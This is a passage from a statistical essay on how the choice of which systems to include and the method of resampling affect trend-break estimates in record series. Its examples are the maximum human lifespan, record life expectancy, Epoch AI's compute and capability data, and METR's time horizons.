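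Dong and colleagues fitted one line up to 1994 and another from 1995 on. The first rose by 0.15 years per year (P = 0.0007), while the second fell by 0.28 years per year, a slope not significantly different from zero (P = 0.27). Data from the Gerontology Research Group (GRG), which keeps a worldwide list, gave similar slopes of 0.12 and −0.14. Dong and colleagues concluded that the yearly maximum had reached a plateau at about 115 years, and that the chance it would exceed 125 in any given year was below 1 in 10,000.

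Vijg said he had assumed the 1995 break in advance, according to NRC's *Nature article is wrong about 115 year limit on human* (2016). Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, objected that Vijg's paper justified the break only by the look of the graph, and that nobody can use the same data both to form a hypothesis and to test it. Rozing, Kirkwood and Westendorp (2017), in *Is there evidence for a limit to human lifespan?*, made a similar objection using Olympic long-jump results, as Medical News Today reported. When they split the results at the 1991 world record, performance seemed to improve before that year and decline after it, but without the split, winning distances increased. Vijg answered that the long jump also has a mechanical limit.

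The break date itself held up under a better method. In *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, the original team used software to search for a break in a revised version of the GRG series. It found one in the mid-1990s, with a rising trend before it and a flat or slightly falling trend after it.

The break depends largely on one person, Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at the age of 122, near the start of the second segment. The two slopes in the original figure differed significantly (p = .02), but when Brown and colleagues reset Calment's age to 114, the difference was no longer significant (p = .09). The second line has only 12 points, so her 8 extra years lower its slope by 0.20 years per year, which is most of the reported fall of 0.28. If she had died at the same age in 2004, the decline would have become a rise.

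Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, found the same dependence in the GRG data. The yearly maximum fell significantly after 1995 (p = 0.03), but without Calment there was no sign of a trend (p = 0.9). *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* disputes the record itself, arguing that the woman who died in 1997 was not Calment, but Lenart and colleagues call her dates meticulously verified.

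Newman and Easteal also noticed that the International Database on Longevity had no data after 2003 from France and the US, which were home to 62% of the validated supercentenarians alive in 2007. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, likewise argued that the yearly maximum age at death followed the number of recorded deaths.

Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, found that lifetimes beyond about 108 have an exponential tail with a scale of 1.39 years. Lenart and colleagues report that the number of people newly recorded as reaching 110 grew by 8% a year in the ten years before Calment's death. Under the frontier formulas, that growth should raise the yearly maximum age at death by 1.39 × ln 1.08, or 0.11 years per year, even if nobody's chances of survival improve. This is most of the rise that Dong and colleagues found before 1995.

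Losing 62% of the people should lower the expected maximum by about 1.3 years. A drop of that size in the last three years of the series lowers the slope of the second line by about 0.13, and Calment accounts for another 0.20. Correcting for both changes the slope from the reported −0.28 to roughly +0.05, with a standard error of about 0.16. The corrected data therefore fit a plateau and a continued rise of 0.15 about equally well.

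Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, rejected the explanation based on the number of deaths. They pointed out that the number of deaths in the data jumped from 5 to 35 in the early 1990s, while the maximum age that Rootzén and Zholud's model predicted rose only from about 113 to 115. But the predicted maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so a sevenfold increase should add only 1.39 × ln 7, or 2.7 years.

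Dong and colleagues also plotted the second- to fifth-oldest deaths of each year, and these followed the same pattern as the oldest. This makes it less likely that one outlier explains the pattern, but missing countries could still produce it, because with an exponential tail a smaller sample lowers all the top ranks by about the same amount. In the worldwide GRG data, Newman and Easteal found that the lower ranks all rose after 1995, and that straight lines fitted them far better than they fitted the top rank.

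The two sides also disagree about individual countries. Newman and Easteal report that in each of the four countries, the average age at death of supercentenarians and the five highest ages trended upwards, and that each country set a new national record after 1995. Milholland and colleagues looked only at the yearly maximum, and report that its slope fell from 0.7 to 0.2 in England and Wales and from 0.2 to −0.3 in France, where Calment's death again falls near the start of the second segment. The US maximum kept rising, and Japan had no data from before the break.

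Dong and colleagues themselves reported that the average age at death of all 534 supercentenarians had not increased since 1968, which is hard to reconcile with a break in 1995. If survival beyond 110 had been improving until the mid-1990s and then stopped, the average should have risen and then levelled off. A flat average suggests that the earlier rise in the maximum came from the growing number of supercentenarians. Milholland and colleagues see the lack of improvement as support for a limit, which is a fair point about survival after 110, but it isn't evidence of a break in the 1990s.

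**How much better the broken model fits.** Berens and Wallis (2016), in *Unclear Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, compared a single line with two separate ones, taking the 1995 break as given. In the IDL data, the comparison was inconclusive, since the AIC favored two lines by 2.5 and the BIC favored one line by 0.5. In the GRG data, after they filled in years missing from the original figure, the AIC favored two lines by 15 and the BIC by 11.

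This is the best statistical evidence for the break, and counting the break date as another parameter would not overturn it. But the series includes Calment, and Berens and Wallis themselves question the assumption of Gaussian noise for maxima. The GRG list also covers ages unevenly. Lenart and colleagues note that a 115-year-old is more likely to attract attention and be listed than someone who dies just after turning 110.

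Dong and colleagues answered all five critiques that *Nature* published in 2017 and stood by their conclusions. According to Medical News Today, Vijg said that 20 years without an increase, despite growing numbers of centenarians, was evidence enough. But calculations by Lenart and colleagues suggest that such a long gap was likely even with no limit to lifespan. On the day Calment died, the chance that anyone would break her record by September 2017 was only about 20%, assuming no limit and 8% annual growth in the number of supercentenarians. An earlier women's record had stood for 54 years.

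In 2018, Milholland and colleagues proposed distinguishing a "limit", an age nobody can survive, from an "effective limit", an age at which the chance of survival falls below a chosen threshold. They claim only that an effective limit exists, and the two sides nearly agree on this. Rootzén and Zholud expected the record to stay below 128 for some time. Belzile and colleagues consider any fixed limit below 130 implausible, but they put the chance that a 110-year-old reaches 130 at less than one in a million. A high, constant death rate is enough to produce an effective limit, even without a break in 1995.

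### Traces and checks

| Mechanism | Trace in the full data | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| More releases of the same quality | More points per year; average and spread keep to their old course | Draw the same number of releases at random from each year, rebuild the running maximum many times and see whether the break survives |
| Change in the database's coverage | The number of entries jumps when a source or country joins or leaves | Refit with only the sources that cover the whole period |
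| Wider spread | Upper percentiles pull away from a steady median | Estimate β from the upper tail in each period, and see whether the same developers moved ahead |
| Exceptional early system | One point far above others of the same date, which stay on trend | Refit without it, and look at the second- to fifth-best systems |
| Noisy scores or best-of-many testing | Record holders score lower when someone tests them again | Run fresh tests, and find out how many variants each developer tried |
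| Real slowdown that records don't show yet | New releases fall below the old trend while the record stands | Compare recent releases with the trend fitted to earlier ones |
| Real acceleration across the field | Median and upper percentiles steepen at about the same time, with steady numbers and spread | Repeat the checks above; the break should survive them |

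## Choosing which systems may enter the series

Researchers must decide which systems belong in a database before they can identify the record-setting ones. If the inclusion rule depends on the plotted quantity, or differs between old and new systems, it can create a trend break by itself. Comparing the frontier with the full data won't always reveal such a break, because the full data include only systems that passed the rule.

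### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's model database, which is separate from its capability index, held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Among other things it records training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. Analysts can restrict the data to models that Epoch AI marks as notable. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

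- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The state-of-the-art criterion applies a record rule to many benchmarks at once. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Records are easy to set on new benchmarks because early submissions have few earlier results to beat. Without any progress, ten benchmarks with ten different submissions each would yield about 29 record holders, while one benchmark with a hundred submissions would yield only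 about five. The number of notable models can therefore grow simply because researchers publish more benchmarks. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers a compute trend, because a record on a small specialist benchmark may take little compute.

A paper that gains 1,500 citations a year needs more than three years to pass the 5,000-citation threshold, so most recent models have to qualify in some other way. If the models that qualify only through citations are mostly small academic ones, the last few years of the series lack small models and the trend steepens towards the end. The threshold has also risen. An older version of the documentation, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required 1,000 citations, which the same paper would reach in eight months. Epoch AI's public FAQ still gives the lower figure, and its changelog up to July 2025 has no entry for the change.

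Training cost closely tracks compute. A model needs to meet only one criterion, so the cost rule adds expensive models to the series. Million-dollar training runs were rare before the late 2010s, so the rule raises the recent end of the series. The older guide did not list this criterion. Using a minimum cost as the only criterion would have a larger effect. Suppose that compute varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that a cost minimum introduced partway through the series removes the lower half of the models. The geometric mean compute of the remaining models is then 6.3 times as high, which equals 16 months of progress at a growth rate of 4 times a year.

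The usage criterion favours large companies' consumer products, most of which are recent. The criteria of historical significance and staff discretion depend on hindsight or judgement. Coverage of early systems also depends on hindsight, since Epoch AI found them mainly in textbooks and reviews, not by systematic search. Only 215 of the models date from before 2010. Epoch AI usually adds prominent models within days of release but can take months to add less prominent ones. Where a model family has several sizes, it prefers the version that used the most compute, so it leaves out many of the smaller versions.

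### Ranks, thresholds and records

Two other subsets of the database are defined directly by training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out, and a large-scale model as one trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. An earlier version of Epoch AI's website defined the frontier as the top five. The student-written *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report* counted about 3,237 models in the full file, 981 notable ones, 491 large-scale ones and 137 frontier ones.

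A top-ten rule is a relaxed record rule. By the stick-shuffling argument, if there is no progress, once ten models exist, model n enters the top ten with probability 10/n. A hundred models would then include about 33 frontier models but only about five records. With more points, a fitted slope depends less on any one system. However, the first ten models all qualify automatically, so the early part of the series needs the same caution as the start of a record series.

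The large-scale rule is a fixed threshold, which can create an acceleration in the full data. The next table assumes that compute is normally distributed around a straight trend, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. All values are in orders of magnitude relative to the threshold.

| Average of all systems | Average of systems above the threshold | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
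| −2 | 0.37 | |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.77 |

The true average rises by 1 in every row, but the average of the qualifying systems rises five times as fast in the last step as in the first. At first, only the very highest systems qualify, and their average stays just above the threshold even as the true average rises. Later, nearly all systems qualify, so their average rises at close to the true rate. A broken-line fit to the large-scale models could easily show this change as a break.

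The running maximum doesn't have this problem. Once one system has passed 10²³ FLOP, every later record is also above that level, so the threshold removes none of them. Any other rule that removes only systems weaker than the best at the time of their release also leaves the records unchanged. Rules that remove or miss the strongest systems distort a frontier series more than they distort a median, and most of the disputes below are about such rules.

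### Training compute under different rules

In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum added older systems and placed a break in 2012, before which compute had doubled about every two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, published in 2022 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, covered 123 milestone systems and placed the break around 2010. Epoch AI's database was originally built for this report. The report also separated a group of large-scale models that appeared in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time.

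| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems | Before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale group | Late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3× |
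| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable, frontier, language and leading companies' models | Recent years | 5–6 months | 4–5× |
| Epoch AI, current summary | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 months | 5× |

Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,000 if it doubles every six months, and 64 if it doubles every ten months.

OpenAI's estimate depends heavily on its last data point. Its chart ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and training compute grew 300,000-fold between them. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, so the two end points alone give the published doubling time of 3.4 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the same calculation would give 4.1 months, or growth of 7.6 times a year instead of 11.5. AlphaGo Zero was a game-playing system that generated its own training data by playing against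 itself, and an analyst could reasonably exclude it from a trend in language or vision models.

Treating the large-scale models as a separate group changes the shape of the curve as well as its slope. A frontier series would jump in late 2015 and then grow 2.3-fold a year, while the remaining systems kept growing about 4-fold a year. Depending on which systems they include, analysts could report an acceleration in 2015 followed by a slowdown, or no change at all. At those rates, the remaining systems would close a tenfold gap in about four years and a hundredfold gap in about eight.

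The later estimates agree much better. In 2024 Epoch AI found growth of 4 to 5 times a year for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. It now estimates growth of about 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The exact cut-off also seems to matter little. When Epoch AI repeated an analysis with the top 5, 10 and 15 models, the slopes did not differ significantly, and starting in 2017, 2018 or 2019 gave very similar results overall.

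The agreement among these rules is reassuring, but their samples overlap heavily and all favour large models, so they are less informative about ordinary ones. In a separate projection of how many models will pass various compute thresholds, Epoch AI warns that well below the frontier, such as at 10²³ FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times the number of notable models it projects.

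Around 2010, the growth rate rose from 1.5 to 4 times a year and stayed there for a decade. Uneven coverage cannot explain a change that large and sustained. But the coverage of Epoch AI's database also improves around 2010, so the choice between 2010 and 2012 as the date of the break depends on a handful of systems near the boundary.

### Which models METR measures

METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs to complete a task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured 12 frontier and 4 near-frontier models released since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the frontier time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

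METR doesn't measure every model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes models whose results will help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. The May 2026 version of the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement. If a missing model would have set a record, the series reaches that level late, and a weaker model released afterwards may wrongly count as a record.

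Of the 33 models in METR's original dataset, 16 were not state of the art, so *How to game the METR plot* overstates its case when it argues that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. But when METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, and 11 of those were state of the art (METR, 2026). One reason it gave for omitting a model was that the model had been far from the frontier at release and was unlikely to change the trend. This is sensible for estimating a frontier trend, but it discards data needed to estimate a median or a 90th percentile.

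The new tasks and the choice of first year had a larger effect on the published trend, as these doubling times show.

| First year in the fit | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had no new measurements for models released before 2023, so the 197-day figure combines old estimates for those models with new ones for the rest. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In both columns, growth is faster when the fit starts later, as it would be if growth had really accelerated. But the fits from 2024 use few models, and none of the six figures shows when a break occurred. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal changepoint analysis if growth stayed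 faster than before.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The frontier crossed this range between early 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and late 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes on the original tasks. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore come from using task length to measure difficulty, although Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

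The original paper plots every measured model, but its headline doubling time is for the frontier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fits a trend to all the models with results on the enlarged task suite. It finds a doubling time of about 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days. This is a weak test of whether including non-frontier models changes the trend, because so few of those models fell short of the state of the art. An appendix adds the models measured only on the original tasks. The results are similar overall, but the models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) introduce a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The kink therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping only record holders. However, the reanalysis did not fit a broken line, and its full dataset still contains only models that METR chose to measure.

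At the top of the scale, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's fitting rule by omitting models above that level. This avoids giving weight to poor measurements. But it removes the newest and strongest systems while keeping weaker ones from the same months, so it can hide an acceleration or even create an apparent slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's public plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

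### One straight line or four segments

Demographers have argued for years about how much a frontier trend depends on which countries it includes. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) took the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year. This maximum had risen in a straight line since 1841, by about three months a year, and they expected the rise to continue for decades. Like the yearly maximum age at death, this series depends only on each year's highest value.

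In *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, Vallin and Meslé (2009) removed Norway's figures from before the 1860s, because missing death records made people seem to live longer than they did. They also removed the series for New Zealand's non-Māori population, added other data and extended the period to 1750–2005. They found four segments instead of one line, with breaks near 1790, 1885 and 1960.

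| Period | Rise in record life expectancy per year | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1790 | About 2 days | |
| 1790–1885 | Just over 1 month | Early success against famine and epidemics |
| 1886–1960 | About 4 months | Pasteur's discoveries and the control of infections |
| Since 1960 | About 2½ months | Better treatment and prevention of heart disease |

The first two rates come from a later summary by Vallin and Meslé (2010) in *Espérance de vie*, and the last two come from an article in the demography magazine N-IUSSP.

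The three breaks have different causes. The one near 1790 comes entirely from the longer period, since Oeppen and Vaupel's series began half a century later.

Whether the series breaks near 1885 depends mainly on whether it includes New Zealand. The country's non-Māori population had the world's highest life expectancy in most years between 1876 and 1940, and until the 1920s its lead over the second-placed country was unusually large. Including New Zealand raises the records around the point where growth speeds up, which straightens the line. Without it, the slope is shallower before 1885 and steeper afterwards, as New Zealand Review of Books' *The Healthy Country?* explains. Removing the early Norwegian figures should have a smaller, opposite effect, because it lowers the start of the series and so steepens the slope before 1885.

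The slowdown after 1960 also appears in a shorter series that keeps some of New Zealand's data. Shkolnikov, Jdanov and colleagues (2011), in *Steep Increase in Best-Practice Cohort Life Expectancy*, started in 1870 and included New Zealand from 1926. Their record series rose by 0.28 years a year from 1870 to 2008, but by only 0.23 from 1960. Excluding New Zealand can't have changed the records after 1960, when other countries led, but it makes the preceding segment steeper and the slowdown larger. The pace since 1960 is only slightly slower than Oeppen and Vaupel's original estimate of three months a year.

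Fully separating the effect of cleaning the data from the effect of changing the start year would take at least four fits, with the original and the cleaned data each fitted from 1750 and from 1841. Adding the two exclusions one at a time would also show how much of the 1885 break comes from each.

Vallin and Meslé argue against including New Zealand because its population was unusual, being small and made up largely of migrants healthy enough to make a long voyage. The non-Māori series also leaves out part of the country's population. *The extraordinary story of life and death*, an extract from a history of health in New Zealand, instead attributes the country's lead to real advantages, including a fairly equal distribution of resources among non-Māori. Shkolnikov and colleagues tested the migrant explanation by comparing New Zealand's death rates in the 1920s with those of Norway, the second-best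 country. If healthy migrants explained the lead, it should have been especially large among older people, but it was pronounced only below the age of 40. They still considered the early data doubtful, so they began in 1926.

This compromise is easier to defend than removing New Zealand merely because it was far ahead. Dropping any leader with an unusually large lead will always make the frontier look more or less regular, depending on where those leads occur. Migration history and data quality are better grounds for exclusion because an analyst can check them without looking at the trend.

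A close fit to a straight line does not rule out a trend break. Shkolnikov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.991 between record life expectancy and calendar year. But a noise-free series that rose by four months a year from 1885 to 1960 and by two and a half months a year from 1960 to 2005 would have a correlation of about 0.995, despite a sharp break. In the series used by Shkolnikov and colleagues, the observed record is 3.6 years above the fitted line in 1870, 2.1 years above it in 1950 and 1.7 years below it in 2008.

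The choice of trend affects forecasts. Shkolnikov and colleagues' line fitted from 1870 gives a record life expectancy of 99.5 years in 2050, while their line fitted from 1960 gives 95.7. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, continued to describe a rise of almost 2.5 years per decade from about 1840 to the present.

### A procedure for choosing the rule

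1. **Fix the rule before looking at the trend.** Write down which systems qualify and why, and keep a dated copy of the database. Use facts that are known at release or within a fixed time after it. Citations in the first year, for example, treat a 2015 model and a 2025 model more equally than total citations do.

2. **Apply it equally to all dates.** If the early systems come from textbooks and the later ones from a systematic search, start the series where the search begins. End it early enough for slow entries to arrive. If a system looks suspicious, find a reason to exclude it that doesn't depend on its distance from the trend, and remove every other system to which the same reason applies.

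3. **Refit under two or three defensible rules.** For training compute, these might be the records, the top ten at release and all models above 1% of the highest training cost. For task length, they might be the record holders and every measured model, each with and without the measurements above 16 hours. Change one thing at a time, so that a shift in the break has an identifiable cause. Epoch AI took a similar approach when it tested four versions of its capability data.

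4. **Report the range of break dates.** Include the rules under which no break appears, and give the slopes on both sides, since a stable date can hide a large change in the size of the break. This range is not a confidence interval. Each date has its own statistical uncertainty, and several rules that share most of their systems can easily agree on the same wrong date.

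## Fitting a break to the record holders and stating its uncertainty

After choosing which systems to include, an analyst has to locate the break and judge how reliable it is. Epoch AI published the score and release date of every model behind its April 2024 result, so anyone can redo the fit and see which models it depends on.

### From 149 models to one date

When Epoch AI added models from before 2023 for this analysis, it found only two from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. The extra models hardly changed the ranking of the others. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd.

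The record rule then leaves 17 of the 149 models. The last column of this table gives the distance of each of those 17 from the best-fitting broken line.

| Record holder | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.0 | 89–116 | −1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 Jan 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 | −1.2 |
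| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 117–130 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | 118–131 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | 125–134 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.4 | 131–138 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 | +2.2 |
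| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.0 | 141–146 | −0.8 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.8 | 144–149 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.8 | 147–154 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148–153 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 152–158 | −0.3 |

Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, more than three per day, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in the data, assuming that no break lies near either end. The sum of squared errors was lowest for a break on 8 April 2024, the day before GPT-4 Turbo came out. The fitted line rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

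According to an erratum, the first published version joined the segments by shifting the second line up or down until it met the first, which gave a worse overall fit than choosing both lines together. Correcting this moved the break by one day, from 9 to 8 April, and changed the slopes by about 0.1.

| Fit | Points per year | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
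| Broken line | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the AIC difference of 5.2 into an evidence ratio of 13.5 (e^(5.2/2)) and the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. Neither figure is the probability that a break occurred.

AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little in a sample of 17. With the standard small-sample correction, AICc, the evidence ratio falls from 13.5 to about 2.2. Even this ratio counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise than estimating a single slope does. The evidence somewhat favours the broken line over the straight one, but not conclusively.

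### Which models the result depends on

The data only loosely determine the break date. Fixing the break at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, raises the sum of squared errors from 138 to 159. The slopes become 9.1 and 16.8, but their ratio is still 1.85. Breaks as early as September 2023 and as late as December 2024 still give a lower AIC than the straight line. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The best-fitting date is five months before that September release, but the series can't really distinguish April from September.

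The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. Four of the six early records came within 97 days of one another, and only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set records in the next two years. If Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG are dropped and the break stays where it is, the early slope falls from 8.3 to 4.5 points a year, the later slope barely changes, at 16.0, and the speed-up becomes 3.6-fold. The scores of those three models are also among the least certain in the series. The fit gives Megatron-Turing NLG and Gemini 3 Pro equal weight, although the first has an interval 33 points wide and the second has one of 7.

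GPT-4 affects the slopes less than its long lead might suggest. Without the March 2023 version, the June 2023 version becomes a record holder with 121.9 points, and the slopes are 8.3 and 16.0, again with the break held fixed. GPT-4 falls near the middle of the early segment, so it shifts that segment up or down without changing its slope much.

The errors don't have constant spread either. Their typical size is 4.3 points before the break and 1.6 after it.

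Epoch AI advises caution with the estimates from before 2023 but says that excluding them does not substantially change its conclusions. However, excluding them leaves only two of the 17 record holders before the break. Epoch AI also says that the index is hard to interpret because it combines many benchmarks, and that it did not compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth. It ran the same kind of fit on METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

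### Two bootstraps

To measure uncertainty, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, which treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population they came from. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. Refitting the model to many such datasets shows how much the estimates vary. Epoch AI did this in two ways to answer different questions.

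The first bootstrap drew 2,000 resamples of the 17 record holders. The broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages test whether the result depends on a few points. They aren't probabilities of a break, because if steady progress happened to produce a bent series, most resamples would be bent too. *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) notes more generally that when a model is overfitted, all its bootstrap replicates are overfitted as well.

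With so few points, resampling also favours the more complex fit, because an average resample contains only 11 different models and AIC counts repeats as new observations. About one resample in eight omits both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which leaves no data between March 2022 and April 2024.

For the second bootstrap, Epoch AI resampled the whole dataset and worked out the record holders afresh each time. This produced its 90% intervals.

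| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the break | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

This method is subject to a well-known failure of the bootstrap, although it looks more complete because it lets which systems are on the frontier change.

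### Why resampling a maximum fails

In 1981 Bickel and Freedman proved that the bootstrap works for a wide range of statistics and gave some counterexamples, including one that concerns the extremes of a sample.

The chance that a single draw misses the top observation is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − 1/n)^n. For large n this is about 1/e, or 37%. In the other 63% of resamples, the maximum is the observed one, as *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* proves. In a further 23% it is the second-highest observation. More data don't reduce this concentration on a few values. A new sample from a continuous distribution would almost never have the same maximum as the old one, and its maximum could well be higher, whereas a resampled maximum can't exceed the observed one.

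*CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) works through the case of uniform draws between 0 and an unknown limit θ. The gap between the maximum and θ, multiplied by the number of draws n, approaches an exponential distribution, in which any single value has zero probability. The bootstrap version of the same quantity, however, is exactly zero at least 63% of the time. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, show that the bootstrap also fails for maxima from unbounded distributions.

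A running maximum has this problem at every date, so a resampled frontier always lies on or below the real one. In Epoch AI's data, the average shortfall is about 2 points at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2025. Strong models were scarcer in the early years, so omitting the leading model lowers the frontier more. Without GPT-4, the frontier stays at GPT-3.5's 118.6 points until June 2023, whereas without Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash reaches 152.9 a month later.

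These shortfalls are modest. It may matter more that the resamples don't vary in the other direction. None contains a rival that overtook GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, although such a model could have appeared. Resampling whole models also doesn't account for errors in their scores. The intervals could therefore be too narrow, but not necessarily, because removing a leader can also change the frontier more than ordinary luck would. The lower end of the date interval is three days after GPT-4's release. On the actual 17 records, a break on that day has an AIC of about 51, which is worse than the straight line's, so the resamples that put the break this early must have frontiers quite unlike the real one.

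The frontier has sampling error even if the database contains every model that matters, when the question is whether the process that produces models has sped up. A similar issue arises in economics, where researchers estimate the most that firms can produce from given inputs by drawing a boundary around the best firms observed. Simar and Wilson (1999), in *Performance of the Bootstrap for DEA Estimators and Iterating the Principle*, argue that this boundary is only an estimate even with data on every firm in an industry, because a new firm could do better than all the existing ones. If the question is only which model led on a given day, measurement error is the main uncertainty left.

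### Remedies from frontier estimation

One remedy is to draw fewer than n observations. In this "m out of n" bootstrap, m grows with n, but m/n shrinks toward zero. A draw of 30 models from 149 includes the top one only 18% of the time, so the maximum varies much more from draw to draw. After rescaling, the gap between the maximum of 30 and the observed maximum indicates how far the maximum of 149 might fall below the true limit. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Swanepoel established in 1986 the conditions under which this works for a sample maximum.

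Bickel and colleagues show that this method is less efficient than the ordinary bootstrap where the ordinary one works, and results can be sensitive to the choice of m. Subsampling is a closely related method that draws without replacement. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) notes that it doesn't require independent observations or an estimate of the tail's shape. That paper's alternative is to simulate from a distribution with the same tail as the data, which is more accurate if its stronger assumptions hold.

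Another approach smooths the data before resampling, so that new observations can fall between the old ones or beyond them. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2008), in *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Nonparametric Frontier Models*, proved that a subsampling bootstrap and a smoothed bootstrap both work for production frontiers. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, replied to Bickel and Freedman that even the ordinary bootstrap can give valid intervals for an endpoint in some situations.

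None of these results covers the break date of a running maximum, where the order of the observations matters and one exceptional model can prevent new records for a year. A subsample of 30 models would also have a fifth of the real release rate, which would lower its frontier.

### Simulating a series with no break

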